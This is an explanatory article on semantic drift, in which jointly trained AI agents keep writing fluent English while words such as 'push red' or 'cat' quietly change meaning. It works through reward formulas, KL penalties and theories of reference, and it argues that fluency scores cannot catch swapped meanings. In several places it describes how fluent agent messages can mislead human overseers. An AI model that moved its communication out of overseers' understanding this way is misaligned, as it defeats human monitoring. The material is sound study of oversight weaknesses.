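# Semantic drift: how agents' fluent messages can change meaning

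## How agents are trained to talk to each other

Semantic drift is a lasting change, caused by training, in what an AI agent's words mean compared with ordinary human use. It can arise when designers train two or more agents to succeed at a shared task and let them coordinate by sending each other sentences in a human language. The sentences may stay grammatical even as a word such as "red" comes to mean something else in the agents' messages. A person who reads the exchange will then misunderstand it without noticing anything odd.

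Much of the work on semantic drift comes from emergent communication, a field in which researchers have agents learn to communicate by solving tasks together. Its experiments are mostly games. In the best-known kind, which *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces to David Lewis's 1969 work, one agent, the speaker, sees information that the other, the listener, has to act on. The speaker writes a message, and the listener reads it and acts. (Some papers call them sender and receiver, or instructor and executor.) Both agents then get a numerical reward, which in the basic version depends on what the speaker saw and what the listener did, but not on the wording of the message.

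### A game with two buttons

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) uses roughly the smallest game in which the meaning of messages can drift. The speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The listener, who cannot see the shape, pushes a red or blue button. Red is correct for a triangle and blue for a square.

How well a pair of agents does on average is their expected reward:

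$$J = \sum_{o,\,m,\,a} p(o)\; S(m \mid o)\; L(a \mid m)\; R(o,a)$$

Here *p(o)* is how often each shape *o* appears, and *S(m | o)* is the probability that the speaker sends message *m* when it sees that shape. *L(a | m)* is the probability that the listener pushes button *a* when it reads that message, and *R(o, a)* is the reward for pushing that button when the speaker has seen shape *o*. The sum runs over all eight combinations of shape, message and button.

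Suppose the two shapes appear equally often, and the reward is 1 for the right button and 0 for the wrong one. The speaker sends "push red" for every triangle and "push blue" for every square, and the listener follows the messages' English meaning. Only two of the eight combinations of shape, message and button occur, each half the time and with a reward of 1, so *J* = 1. If both agents swap the meanings of the messages, the speaker sends "push blue" for triangles and the listener responds by pushing red, and *J* is still 1.

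| Shape | Message in the English code | Message in the reversed code | Button pushed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | "push red" | "push blue" | red | 1 |
| Square | "push blue" | "push red" | blue | 1 |

The most a pair of agents can earn is 1, and only these two codes earn it. The formula rewards agreement between the agents. An English speaker with a reversed listener earns 0, because every message leads to the wrong button, and a listener that ignores the messages and guesses earns ½ on average. But *R* contains no *m*, so it gives the English code no advantage over the reversed one. Jacob and colleagues note that when both agents learn together, almost every starting point leads to one of these two codes. Someone who predicted the reversed pair's buttons from a log, reading the messages as English, would be wrong every time, even though the pair always chooses the right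 button.

### Learning from text, then from reward

Designers who want English messages usually start from a language model rather than an untrained network. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) given the words so far. In pretraining, designers adjust the network on a large body of human text until it gives high probability to the words people wrote. They can train a speaker that has to describe pictures in the same way, using human captions. At this stage the agent's words mean roughly what they mean in the text, because the agent has only learned to imitate that text.

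Imitation does not make an agent good at a particular task, so the second phase of training is reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which an agent observes a state, chooses an action (for a speaker, a message), receives a reward, and updates its policy to get more reward over time. The policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions based on what the agent observes.

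Policy-gradient methods apply the update directly to those probabilities. Suppose that in the two-button game, pretraining has left the speaker sending the English message nine times in ten and the listener following its English meaning nine times in ten. On one round, the speaker sees a triangle and by chance sends "push blue", and the listener, also by chance, pushes red. The reward is 1. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method used in several of the drift experiments, adjusts each network's parameters to raise the log-probability of the choice it just made, with a step proportional to the reward. This makes "push blue" a little more likely for triangles and red a little more likely after "push blue", even though both choices were mistakes by the standard of English.

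Both agents slip in only one round in a hundred here, while both follow English in 81, so from this starting point the pair should settle on the English code. But Jacob and colleagues proved that from other starting points a pair can end up with the reversed code, even when the listener begins with mostly English meanings.

In that example, both agents learned at once from a shared reward, each adapting to the other. This joint training made the reversed code possible. Designers can instead use a fixed listener, which they train on human language and then freeze. It may still push the wrong button sometimes, but it cannot learn a new habit from the mistake, so the speaker does best by sending the message the listener already understands. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested both arrangements in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. Their speaker sees a target picture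 and a distractor and sends a sentence, from which the listener has to pick out the target. A correct pick scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The joint listener learns alongside the speaker, while the fixed one learns beforehand from human captions that fit the target better than the distractor.

Translation is a more realistic case. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one agent translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. They pretrained each agent on its own language pair, then trained the two together on French sentences with known German translations. The first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The second agent learned to produce that German from whatever English the first one wrote. This basic set-up does not compare the English with a correct translation.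 If the first agent began writing "cat" for dogs and the second learned to translate "cat" as the German word for "dog", the German would be correct and the reward would be high.

### Three ways to compare messages with human language

Because the task reward doesn't constrain how agents word their messages, researchers add measures of how close the messages are to human language. Three of these measures appear often in research on semantic drift.

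A fluency score is the log-probability that a language model assigns to a message based only on its text, with no information about what the message refers to. The model assigns a probability to each word given the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole message. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If a model gave "push" a probability of 0.01 as the first word and "red" a probability of 0.2 after "push", the message "push red" would have a probability of 0.002 and a score of about −6.2 (in natural logarithms). Scores nearer zero mean likelier text, and incoherent strings of words get very low scores. Lazaridou and colleagues write this score as log *p(m)*. Lee and colleagues include a similar score in the reward to measure a message's "Englishness".

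A conditional score, log *p(m | i)*, is the log-probability that a model assigns to a message *m* given the thing it describes, here an image *i*. The model must have learned from images paired with human descriptions, so that a message scores well when people would plausibly have written it about that image. Lee and colleagues use a related score that measures how well the image fits, given the message.

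They illustrate the difference with an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraint, it might send "floopy globber". A fluency requirement would rule that out but still allow "democracy is a political system", which is fluent English but unrelated to the animals. If the message must also match the picture, the agent can send sentences like "a pair of elephants and a large feline". In the two-button game, both messages are ordinary English, so a fluency score does little to distinguish the two codes. A model trained on people playing the game in English would, given a triangle, assign a high conditional score to "push red" and a low one to "push blue".

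The KL penalty compares two models rather than grading a single message. Its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Designers keep a copy of the model from before reward training as a reference, and subtract from the reward a cost that grows as the agent's output distribution π moves away from that of the reference:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(m) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\big]$$

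Lambert explains that the penalty is large when the new model gives high probability to outputs that were unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose the reference speaker, on seeing a triangle, sends "push red" with probability 0.9 and "push blue" with probability 0.1, and reward training would swap these probabilities. The divergence between the two speakers on that shape is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. With β at 0.1, the penalty for switching is 0.18. If the listener has already adopted the reversed code, switching raises the speaker's expected reward on triangles from 0.1 to 0.9, which is more than enough to offset the penalty. With β at 1, the penalty would be 1.76, which exceeds the gain. How well the penalty protects against drift therefore depends on its weight and on how much the task rewards drifting.

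Lambert reports that most systems that learn from human feedback still use a KL penalty in 2026. However, some recent training runs leave it out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β, the penalty's weight, is zero, the objective does not refer to the original model. Any human usage must then survive for other reasons, for instance because it also serves the task or because training never pushes against it.

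### Why use English in the first place

Agents can do very well at a task using codes of their own. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one speaker from scratch on the task reward alone, with a vocabulary of 100 arbitrary symbols. On the harder picture pairs, the listener trained jointly with it chose correctly 98% of the time, the best result of any speaker they tried. Human listeners given its messages chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

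That gap is the main reason for starting from natural language. Lazaridou and colleagues' end goal is communication with humans, and Lee and colleagues cite interpretability and interaction with people as the benefits of keeping agents' messages in English. Jacob and colleagues have in mind systems in which one part plans and another carries out the plan. If the planner's instructions are in English, a person can in principle follow what the system is about to do, or step in and give the instructions. An overseer, meaning a person or program that reads agents' messages to judge what the agents are doing, relies on the words having their usual meanings.

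Most current systems of language-model agents exchange information in natural language, according to *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025). Many of these systems use models that were not trained together, but some large models are now trained jointly on a shared reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents, a chief executive and up to eight specialists, that write to each other on a message board. All the agents run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, and every word they write gets the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward. The training also penalises faulty tool calls and hiring too few specialists, but it does not penalise using a word in an odd sense. *NeuroMAS* (2026) describes a network of agents that pass sampled text to one another. Each agent has its own trainable parameters, and all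 of them learn by REINFORCE from one final reward.

Rewarding agents only for the outcome can change how they communicate. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) jointly trained a coordinator that asks questions and participants that answer them from documents, basing the reward only on the quality of the final decision. The coordinator questioned every participant in 80.6% of validation problems drawn from legal contracts before this share rose to 100%, although the reward included no term for doing so. The coordinator changed whom it asked, but this result does not show whether any words changed meaning.

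Other training methods do take the messages themselves into account. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that gives separate credit for statements that share information and for requests, and adds a penalty for departing from a reference model. So the wording of messages has no bearing on the reward in some current training, but not in all of it.

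The worry in every case is that agents trained together may keep writing good English after their words stop meaning what an English reader takes them to mean. An overseer would spot "floopy globber" at once, but "push blue" looks the same whether it comes from a reversed speaker or an English one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the same possibility for language models in general, suggesting that a protocol could remain grammatically readable while its working meaning depended on internal states that human readers do not recover from the text.

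## What counts as a word changing its meaning

Researchers look for semantic drift in the speaker, in the message's fit with its target, or in the listener. Lee and colleagues check whether the speaker's English still corresponds to the sentence it had to translate. They call one kind of failure "token flipping", in which the speaker picks up a new use for an English word during reward training and keeps using it that way, as when one of their models wrote "punk" for "child". Lazaridou and colleagues say a message has drifted semantically when it does not fit the literal content of the picture, and they measure this fit with the conditional score. Jacob and colleagues' two-button listener starts out with English meanings if, for each instruction, it is more likely than not to push the button named. It has drifted if training leaves it more likely than not to push the other one.

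These tests can disagree even in the two-button game, where "push red" is the English message for a triangle.

| Speaker's code | Listener's code | Does the message fit the shape? | Does the listener push the button named? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | yes | yes | 1 |
| Reversed | English | no | yes | 0 |
| English | Reversed | yes | no | 0 |
| Reversed | Reversed | no | no | 1 |

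If only the speaker reverses its code, a test of the message's fit detects drift, but a test of the listener does not. If only the listener reverses its code, only the listener test detects drift. Joint training would not leave a pair mismatched in either way, but giving one agent from a reversed pair a new partner can create a mismatch.

The tests also differ in how much they count as drift. One of Lee and colleagues' speakers, trained with a reward for fluency, had to translate a French sentence about an old man in a black jacket and wrote "a old man in a jacket". Because the speaker left out "black", the English no longer corresponds fully to the French, but every word in it has its usual meaning. A low conditional score can likewise come from one bad caption. Jacob and colleagues' criterion counts too little as drift, since a listener whose rate of following "push red" falls from 95%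 to 55% has not drifted by their definition.

### Counting words against things

These differences are easier to handle in a table with a row for each word, showing how often the word goes with each thing. For a speaker, the things are what it was looking at when it used the word. For a listener, they are what it picks or does after reading the word. A word has drifted if training has lastingly moved the agent's row for that word away from the row human speakers produce for the same things.

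Suppose people and two agents each name 100 pictures of dogs and 100 pictures of cats.

| | "dog" for dogs | "dog" for cats | "cat" for dogs | "cat" for cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Careless agent | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Agent after a meaning swap | 5 | 95 | 95 | 5 |

One simple way to put a number on the difference is

$$d(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t} \big|\,q_{\text{agent}}(t \mid w) - q_{\text{human}}(t \mid w)\,\big|$$

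where *q(t | w)* is the share of a word's uses that go with thing *t*. The distance is 0 when agent and people use the word for the same things in the same proportions, and 1 when their uses do not overlap at all. For "dog" it is 0.15 for the careless agent and 0.90 for the agent after a meaning swap, in which two words exchange what they stand for.

The closest published measure comes from colour naming. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained speakers on colour names that people had used in a game of picking out one colour from three, and then trained speaker and listener together to succeed at that game. For each colour word, they averaged the coordinates of all the colours a speaker had called by that name, did the same for people, and took the distance between the two averages. They then averaged these distances over the words the agents used. This measure could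 miss a speaker using "pink" for a much wider range of colours if the centre of that range stayed the same, a change that a full table of the names given to each colour would show.

Their data also show that comparisons with people need care. The best speaker agents matched the human name for a colour only 79% of the time after imitation training, and could not have reached 100%, because different people gave the same colour different names. People also change their wording with the situation, calling one colour "green" when the alternatives were grey and blue, but "sage" when the alternatives were other greens. An agent tested only among similar greens would seem to have abandoned "green" if it were compared with people who had easier choices.

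Agents trained only to imitate people, without reward training, scored 14.7 or 20.3 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, depending on whether they saw the competing colours. Part of any measured distance therefore comes from imperfect imitation. Isolating the effect of reward training requires measuring the same agent before and after it.

The table works best for words like "dog" and "red". Words like "not" and "before" do not stand for things in a picture, so the columns would have to represent whole situations, such as a dog with a collar and a dog without one.

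### Errors, lies and broken sentences

An ordinary captioning model makes mistakes even before any reward training. Lazaridou and colleagues' captioner wrote "mike is wearing a hat" about a scene in which a girl called Jenny wears a hat, though it had no reward training that could have led it to rename her. One of their reward-trained speakers wrote "the tent is in the tree" about the same scene, apparently using "tree" to mean "ground". Both captions misdescribe the picture, and neither is enough on its own to tell whether the speaker made a mistake or uses the word in a new way.

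How little a single message proves is easy to calculate. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a speaker has swapped "dog" and "cat". The speaker then calls a dog "cat". A speaker with the swapped code does this 95% of the time, and one that names animals as people do does it 5% of the time. The chance of a swap rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.16$$

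so a slip is still much the likelier explanation. If the speaker does it for three dogs in a row, and its slips are independent, the chance is about 99%. But if the alternative is the careless agent, which slips 20% of the time, three in a row leave the overseer at roughly even odds.

Lee and colleagues ruled out chance for "punk" because the model used it repeatedly, in 15 of the 35 examples whose reference translation contained "child". No training text had linked the two words. Without a check like this on the training text, repeated misuse could have a cause other than a change in meaning. A speaker that cannot tell huskies from wolves will repeatedly write "wolf" for huskies, and it may have done so since imitation training.

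The listener's response helps show whether the pair has come to rely on such a habit. A fixed listener will keep picking wolves when it receives "wolf". A listener in joint training can learn that this speaker's "wolf" often means a husky, and start picking huskies. The speaker then earns reward for saying "wolf", so training doesn't correct the error. The error has become part of the pair's code, even though the speaker's messages look the same as before.

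Lies also change the speaker's table. A speaker trying to make its listener push the wrong button will send "push blue" for a triangle, just as a reversed speaker does. But a lie works only while the listener still understands the message as English. If the listener learns to push red when it reads "push blue", the lie fails and the two agents have a reversed code. In most drift experiments the agents share rewards, so the speaker gains nothing by misleading its partner, and lying is an unlikely explanation. It is more plausible when agents have conflicting goals.

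For an ambiguous word, the human row already has more than one large entry. People use "bat" for an animal and for a piece of sports equipment. An agent that describes only baseball games will use the word in one sense, but so will people who describe the same games. If both describe a mixed set of pictures and the agent has learned to use "bat" only for the animal, the word has narrowed, which counts as drift under the working definition. This also fits an older use of the term. Jacob and colleagues note that in research on human languages, "semantic drift" covers general words becoming specific, specific words becoming general, and words for parts coming to stand for wholes.

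Grammar can break down while the meanings of words stay almost the same. Lee and colleagues' speaker, when trained on task reward alone, described a football player talking to a coach as "a player football american football american and red talking a coach". The sentence is ungrammatical, but "player", "red" and "coach" are still used for the right things. Lazaridou and colleagues call loss of fluency and grammar "structural drift" and score it separately. In their larger experiment, a strategy game, Jacob and colleagues prevented structural drift by letting the speaker choose only from the 500 most common instructions in a set written by people, so any drift they found there had to be in what the instructions meant to the agents.

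Jargon is harder to classify, because it can be useful and still baffle an outsider. Programmers say that a test is "green" when it passes. An agent that writes this is using the colour word oddly by the general public's standards but normally by programmers' standards. The human table therefore has to come from the people whose language the agent is supposed to share. If two agents develop such a use by themselves, it counts as drift however well it works. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) also separates drift from performance. Its simulations of colour naming measure drift as distance from the human vocabulary, and a vocabulary far from the human one may still be consistent and useful to the agents.

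*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses the wider term "language drift" for any new linguistic behaviour that a model acquires from reward training, including prose so idiosyncratic that users need a plain-English translation. Such prose may be hard to follow even if all its words keep their meanings, whereas semantic drift can make a sentence wrong while leaving it easy to follow.

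### Private implications and agreed names

A sentence can also carry more information between two agents than its words express. Lazaridou and colleagues built a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target picture, so everything it sent was fluent and true. In one round it sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in the distractor picture too, so a human listener could only guess, but the listener trained with the speaker picked the right picture. The two agents had evidently attached extra information to the sentence, which Lazaridou and colleagues suggest might have been that the hat was yellow, or even that the picture was darker.

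They call this pragmatic drift, and estimate it by comparing how often the trained listener and human listeners succeed. When reward training affected only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, people did slightly better than the trained listener (92% against 88%). When training also changed the networks both agents used to process images, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%.

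In the table, "Mike" is still used for Mike and "hat" for hats, so no word has drifted. But a private implication can be hard to distinguish from a change in a word's meaning. If the speaker began to write "hat" only for yellow hats, while people kept using the word for hats of every colour, the private implication would appear as a narrower use of "hat". One message about one pair of pictures cannot show which of the two has happened.

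Human partners do something similar on purpose. When two people keep referring to the same object, they try out descriptions until they find one that suits them both, and then reuse it. In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called these agreements conceptual pacts. In a typical experiment, two people have to identify abstract shapes, and "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur". Neither has changed their mind about what a dinosaur is. The pact is also specific to that pair. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) notes that the same expression can slow down or confuse a different partner.

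Lazaridou and colleagues compare their agents' private understandings to pacts, and an outsider who overhears a pact can be as lost as one who reads a drifted message. But a pact is temporary, and both people can drop it when they talk to someone else. After joint training, the new use is in the agents' parameters, so they may carry it into conversations with partners who never learned it.

Agents can also talk to each other repeatedly without any training in between. In the one controlled comparison with people, they did not form pacts. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play such a shape-naming game and compared them with 42 human pairs. Partners who describe the same shapes will share some words anyway, so the researchers also made artificial pairs by combining rounds from different games in which speakers described the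 same shape at about the same stage.

Among people, about one turn in five contained wording that the partners shared, and the odds were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among the GPT-5 agents, average overlap was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. Their long descriptions were alike because the same model wrote them all, whether or not the two agents had exchanged messages. People also shortened their descriptions as the game went on, while the agents barely did. But each agent pair mentioned a given shape only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 times for people, and was not penalized for long messages. Longer games with a penalty for each word might produce different results. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models formed such shorthand only when training rewarded both success and brevity.

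### What fixes the meaning of an agent's word

Counting the reversed pair's messages shows how the two agents use "push blue". It doesn't settle whether the phrase now *means* "push red" in their messages or whether the agents are misusing an English sentence in a way that happens to suit them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists answer this differently because they disagree about what determines the meaning of a language model's words.

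On one view, a word's history fixes what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence wrongly crediting him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches and calls an elm a "beech" has said something false about the tree, because the word still refers to beeches.

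If an agent belongs to the community of English speakers, "cat" in its messages refers to cats even when the agent writes it for every dog, so those messages are false. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. So one could hold that the word refers to cats while the agent, if an agent can refer at all, is referring to the dog.

Whether a word has changed its meaning then depends on who belongs to the community, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. They think models that talk with people in ordinary ways seem at first to belong. Two agents that learned English from text and then talked only to each other during reward training have a weaker claim, since no English speaker corrected them. If they have become a community of their own, a word's history could include when they began using it for something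 else.

The view has opponents. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history does not in general explain what it refers to. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who look for meaning inside the language user. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a difficulty that bears on drift. They accept that most of a model's words could inherit their meaning from human text, much as the words on a photocopy do. But when they asked GPT-4 to invent a name for a real historical figure and describe him, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life was recognisably Robespierre's. Presumably no human text had used that name for him, so the model could not have inherited the connection.

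A drifted word is in a similar position. "Punk" can inherit its old meaning from people, but no human text gave it the meaning "child", so that meaning must come from somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider several possible sources, including the reader's understanding and the model's own intentions. If the reader's understanding decides, "punk" has its old meaning for an English-speaking overseer and its new one for the trained listener. Lederman and Mahowald find the hypothesis that models have intentions the simpler explanation, though it relies on a contested theory of what it is to have an intention.

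Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, and less from what it refers to. For example, a postage stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered, and it would still be a stamp if it were made of glass or too small to see. What a word refers to is one part of its role, and some meaningful words, such as "justice", have no clear referent.

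Piantadosi and Hill hold that finding out what a system means by a word requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, so a log of its messages would not be enough. On this view, whether a word has changed its meaning depends on how far the change has spread inside the agent. If the agent writes "cat" for pictures of dogs but otherwise still connects the word with purring and kittens, only part of the word's meaning has moved. If "cat" has also taken over the connections to barking, leads and puppies, it has the meaning that "dog" used to have.

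Some researchers measure change in text using a method that fits this view better than the word–thing table does. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tracks 17 words on two online platforms by comparing each word's nearest neighbours (the words closest to it in usage) in different periods. This can show that a community has started using a word in new contexts, but it could easily miss a swap between "red" and "blue", because they already have much the same neighbours.

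One can also look for a word's meaning in how the two agents use it. In David Lewis's signalling games, a signal has a meaning because sender and receiver coordinate on it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose a related test, by which a model's internal states connect to the world if training selected them for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. Joint training seems to select for this in the reversed pair. The speaker's "push blue" carries the information that it saw a triangle, and the listener succeeds by acting on it. By this standard the phrase has a new meaning, and the pair misuses it only when one of them goes back to using it in its English sense.

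The disagreement affects what an overseer could accuse the speaker of. If history fixes the meaning and the agents still count as English speakers, "push blue" was the wrong instruction for a triangle. If the pair's own use fixes the meaning, the instruction was right and the overseer misread it. The word–thing table is the same in both cases because it compares the agents with people regardless of whose use of the word is correct.

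## Why a fluency score cannot detect swapped meanings

Filling in a word–thing table requires knowing what the speaker was looking at when it wrote each message. A fluency score requires only the message. That makes it cheap to compute, and also makes it nearly useless against a meaning swap. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A message's fluency score depends only on its wording.
2. The task reward does not depend on which word the agents use for which thing, as long as they agree.
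3. The agents can reassign their words so that nearly the same sentences come up about equally often.

If these premises hold, an objective that adds fluency to task reward gives a swapped code almost the same total as the human one. Training won't necessarily produce a swap, because a pair of agents that starts out mostly following English should still settle on it. But the fluency score does almost nothing to help that pair settle, or to bring a pair with swapped meanings back to English. All three premises have exceptions, some of which are useful to designers.

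### A score for wording alone

"Push blue" gets the same fluency score whether the speaker is looking at a triangle or a square. A larger language model better estimates how likely people are to write "push blue", but it still gives the message the same score for both shapes. Even a fluent English speaker who saw only the message could not tell whether it was the right one to send.

The premise fails when earlier text describes the scene. A log might contain the rules of the game, then "The card shows a triangle", then the instruction. A good model should assign a higher probability to "push red" than to "push blue" in that log. The fluency score is then a conditional score, with words in place of the picture. Agents' conversations often describe part of their situation, so in practice a score may fall between a pure fluency score and a conditional one.

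This helps only if the description uses words as people do. Suppose the speaker writes the description too, and has also swapped "triangle" and "square". When it sees a triangle, it writes "The card shows a square. Push blue." The two changes cancel out, so the text follows the rules.

### A reward for agreement

As the two-button game showed, a speaker and listener can earn the full reward with either code, as long as both use the same one. This is not true when the listener is fixed, because a speaker that reverses the code then earns nothing.

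If 5% of the speaker's messages go to a person, or to a program that gives words their standard meanings, a reversed speaker fails on those messages and its pair loses 0.05 of reward on average. This penalty discourages the reversed code but doesn't rule it out, because a speaker that can tell its readers apart could learn to use English with the outside reader and the reversed code with its partner.

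Pretraining also makes some swaps harder to learn. A listener pretrained on a large body of English text has connected "red" with many other words and sentences, so it may need many updates before it acts on "red" as if it were "blue". But once a speaker and listener have completed the swap, they receive the same reward as before.

### What a swap costs in the two-button game

Suppose triangles make up 70% of scenes and squares 30%. A language model gives "push red" a log-probability of −9.0 and "push blue" −9.2, and the designers multiply the fluency score by 0.1 before adding it to the task reward. For a code that sends message *m(o)* for shape *o*, the average score is

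$$F = \sum_o p(o)\,\log p(m(o))$$

| Code | Average fluency score | Weighted score | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7 × (−9.0) + 0.3 × (−9.2) = −9.06 | −0.906 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Reversed | 0.7 × (−9.2) + 0.3 × (−9.0) = −9.14 | −0.914 | 1 | 0.086 |

The swap costs 0.008, less than a hundredth of the reward for pushing the right button. If "push blue" is the likelier sentence and the two log-probabilities change places, the reversed code comes out ahead by 0.008. In general, with shapes 1 and 2, English messages *m*₁ and *m*₂, and weight λ, the swap costs

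$$\lambda\,\big(p(o_1)-p(o_2)\big)\big(\log p(m_1)-\log p(m_2)\big)$$

This is zero when the shapes are equally common or the sentences equally likely, and negative when the more common shape has the less likely sentence. The negative case can happen because sentence frequencies in a large body of text have no particular connection with the frequencies of scenes in a game. They don't even follow the frequencies of things in the world very well. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, calls this reporting bias, the tendency of people to write about unusual things more often than obvious ones. For example, he asks whether one is more likely to come across the phrase "pigs fly" or "pigs walk".

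Raising the weight on fluency widens the gap between the two codes' scores but cannot change which code scores higher. With a weight of 5, one code's weighted fluency score is 0.4 higher, and that code may be the wrong one. Above 5, the pair does better by sending the likelier sentence for every shape and always pushing the button that is right for triangles. This lowers its task reward by 0.3 but improves its fluency score.

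A language model trained on people playing this game would at least give the right code a higher score. If it learned to give the two messages probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the penalty for the swap would be 0.1 × 0.4 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.034, which is still small. The penalty would be zero if the shapes were equally common.

Suppose the designers instead use a model that takes the shape as input and gives the right English message a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05. With the same weight of 0.1, the penalty for the swap is 0.1 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.29, which is more than 35 times the penalty under the fluency score. This penalty does not depend on how common the shapes are, and it always favours the English meanings.

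### The reference model in a KL penalty

Designers often use a KL penalty rather than a bare fluency score, and the same distinction applies to the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derived the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty. If π₀ is the reference model, *r* the reward and β the penalty's weight, the best policy gives a string *x* the probability

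$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is a prior and the reward acts as evidence. The formula explains why the penalty is good at preserving fluency. A string that the reference model considers very unlikely needs a very large reward to become common. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring strings, however odd they are.

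Korbak and colleagues write the formula for whole strings, with no scene. For a speaker facing a listener whose habits are fixed for the moment, the same derivation works for each scene *o* separately:

$$\pi^*(m \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\,\pi_0(m \mid o)\,\exp\!\big(r(o,m)/\beta\big)$$

The prior can favour the human meanings of words only if it is conditional on the scene. If the reference model is an ordinary language model, π₀(m | o) is just π₀(m), which is the same for every scene. The prior then favours English sentences in general, and only the reward ties a particular sentence to a particular scene. The reward depends on what the listener does, so the speaker adopts whatever code the listener has. If the reference model takes the scene as input, the prior already contains the human pairing of words and things, and the speaker departs from that pairing only if the reward outweighs the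 prior.

Take a speaker that sees a triangle and can send only the two messages. The text-only reference model makes "push red" e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely as "push blue". The reference model that sees the shape makes it 19 times as likely. The reward is 1 if the listener pushes the right button. The chance that the best policy sends "push blue" is then:

| Reference model | English listener, β = 0.5 | Reversed listener, β = 0.5 | Reversed listener, β = 0.1 |
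|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only text | 10% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Sees the shape | 1% | 28% | 99.9% |

When β is 0.5, the conditional prior (but not the text-only prior) keeps the speaker mostly using words with their English meanings, even though the listener has reversed the code and doing so brings no reward. When β is 0.1, the speaker follows the reversed listener under either prior. Under the conditional prior, the two messages are equally likely when β is 1/ln 19, or about 0.34.

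With a weight of 0.1, the 0.29 calculated above is how much lower a pair scores when both agents use the reversed code than when both use English, since either pair earns the full task reward. But a speaker whose listener has already changed would lose the entire reward of 1 by going back to English alone. So a conditional penalty can make the English code better overall and still be too weak to bring back a pair that has left it.

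The text-only penalty has a more general weakness, which appears when it is averaged over scenes:

$$\mathbb{E}_o\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_0\big) = I(m;o) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

The mutual information *I(m; o)* measures how much someone who knows the code can learn about the scene from the message, and π̄ is how often the speaker sends each message overall. A swap doesn't change the mutual information, because "push blue" now identifies a triangle just as well as "push red" did. The swap can change the penalty only by changing the overall frequencies, so if those stay the same, both codes get the same penalty, whatever its weight.

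### Can text hold a word in place?

The argument is easy to make for buttons, because "red" and "blue" have nearly identical roles in the game. Their roles differ more in human text. A speaker that has swapped "red" and "green" everywhere will write "blood is green", and a language model will give that sentence a low probability even though it is grammatical. Perhaps a fluency score can detect swaps, then, because text contains a great deal of knowledge about the world.

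The evidence for this is fairly good. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which researchers matched the vocabularies of text-based models for different languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the system which words corresponded. That could not work if words could be swapped without changing the pattern of relations between them. They also cite a model that recovered key features of the geometry of colour space from text, and language models that could match their colour concepts to real colours after a few examples.

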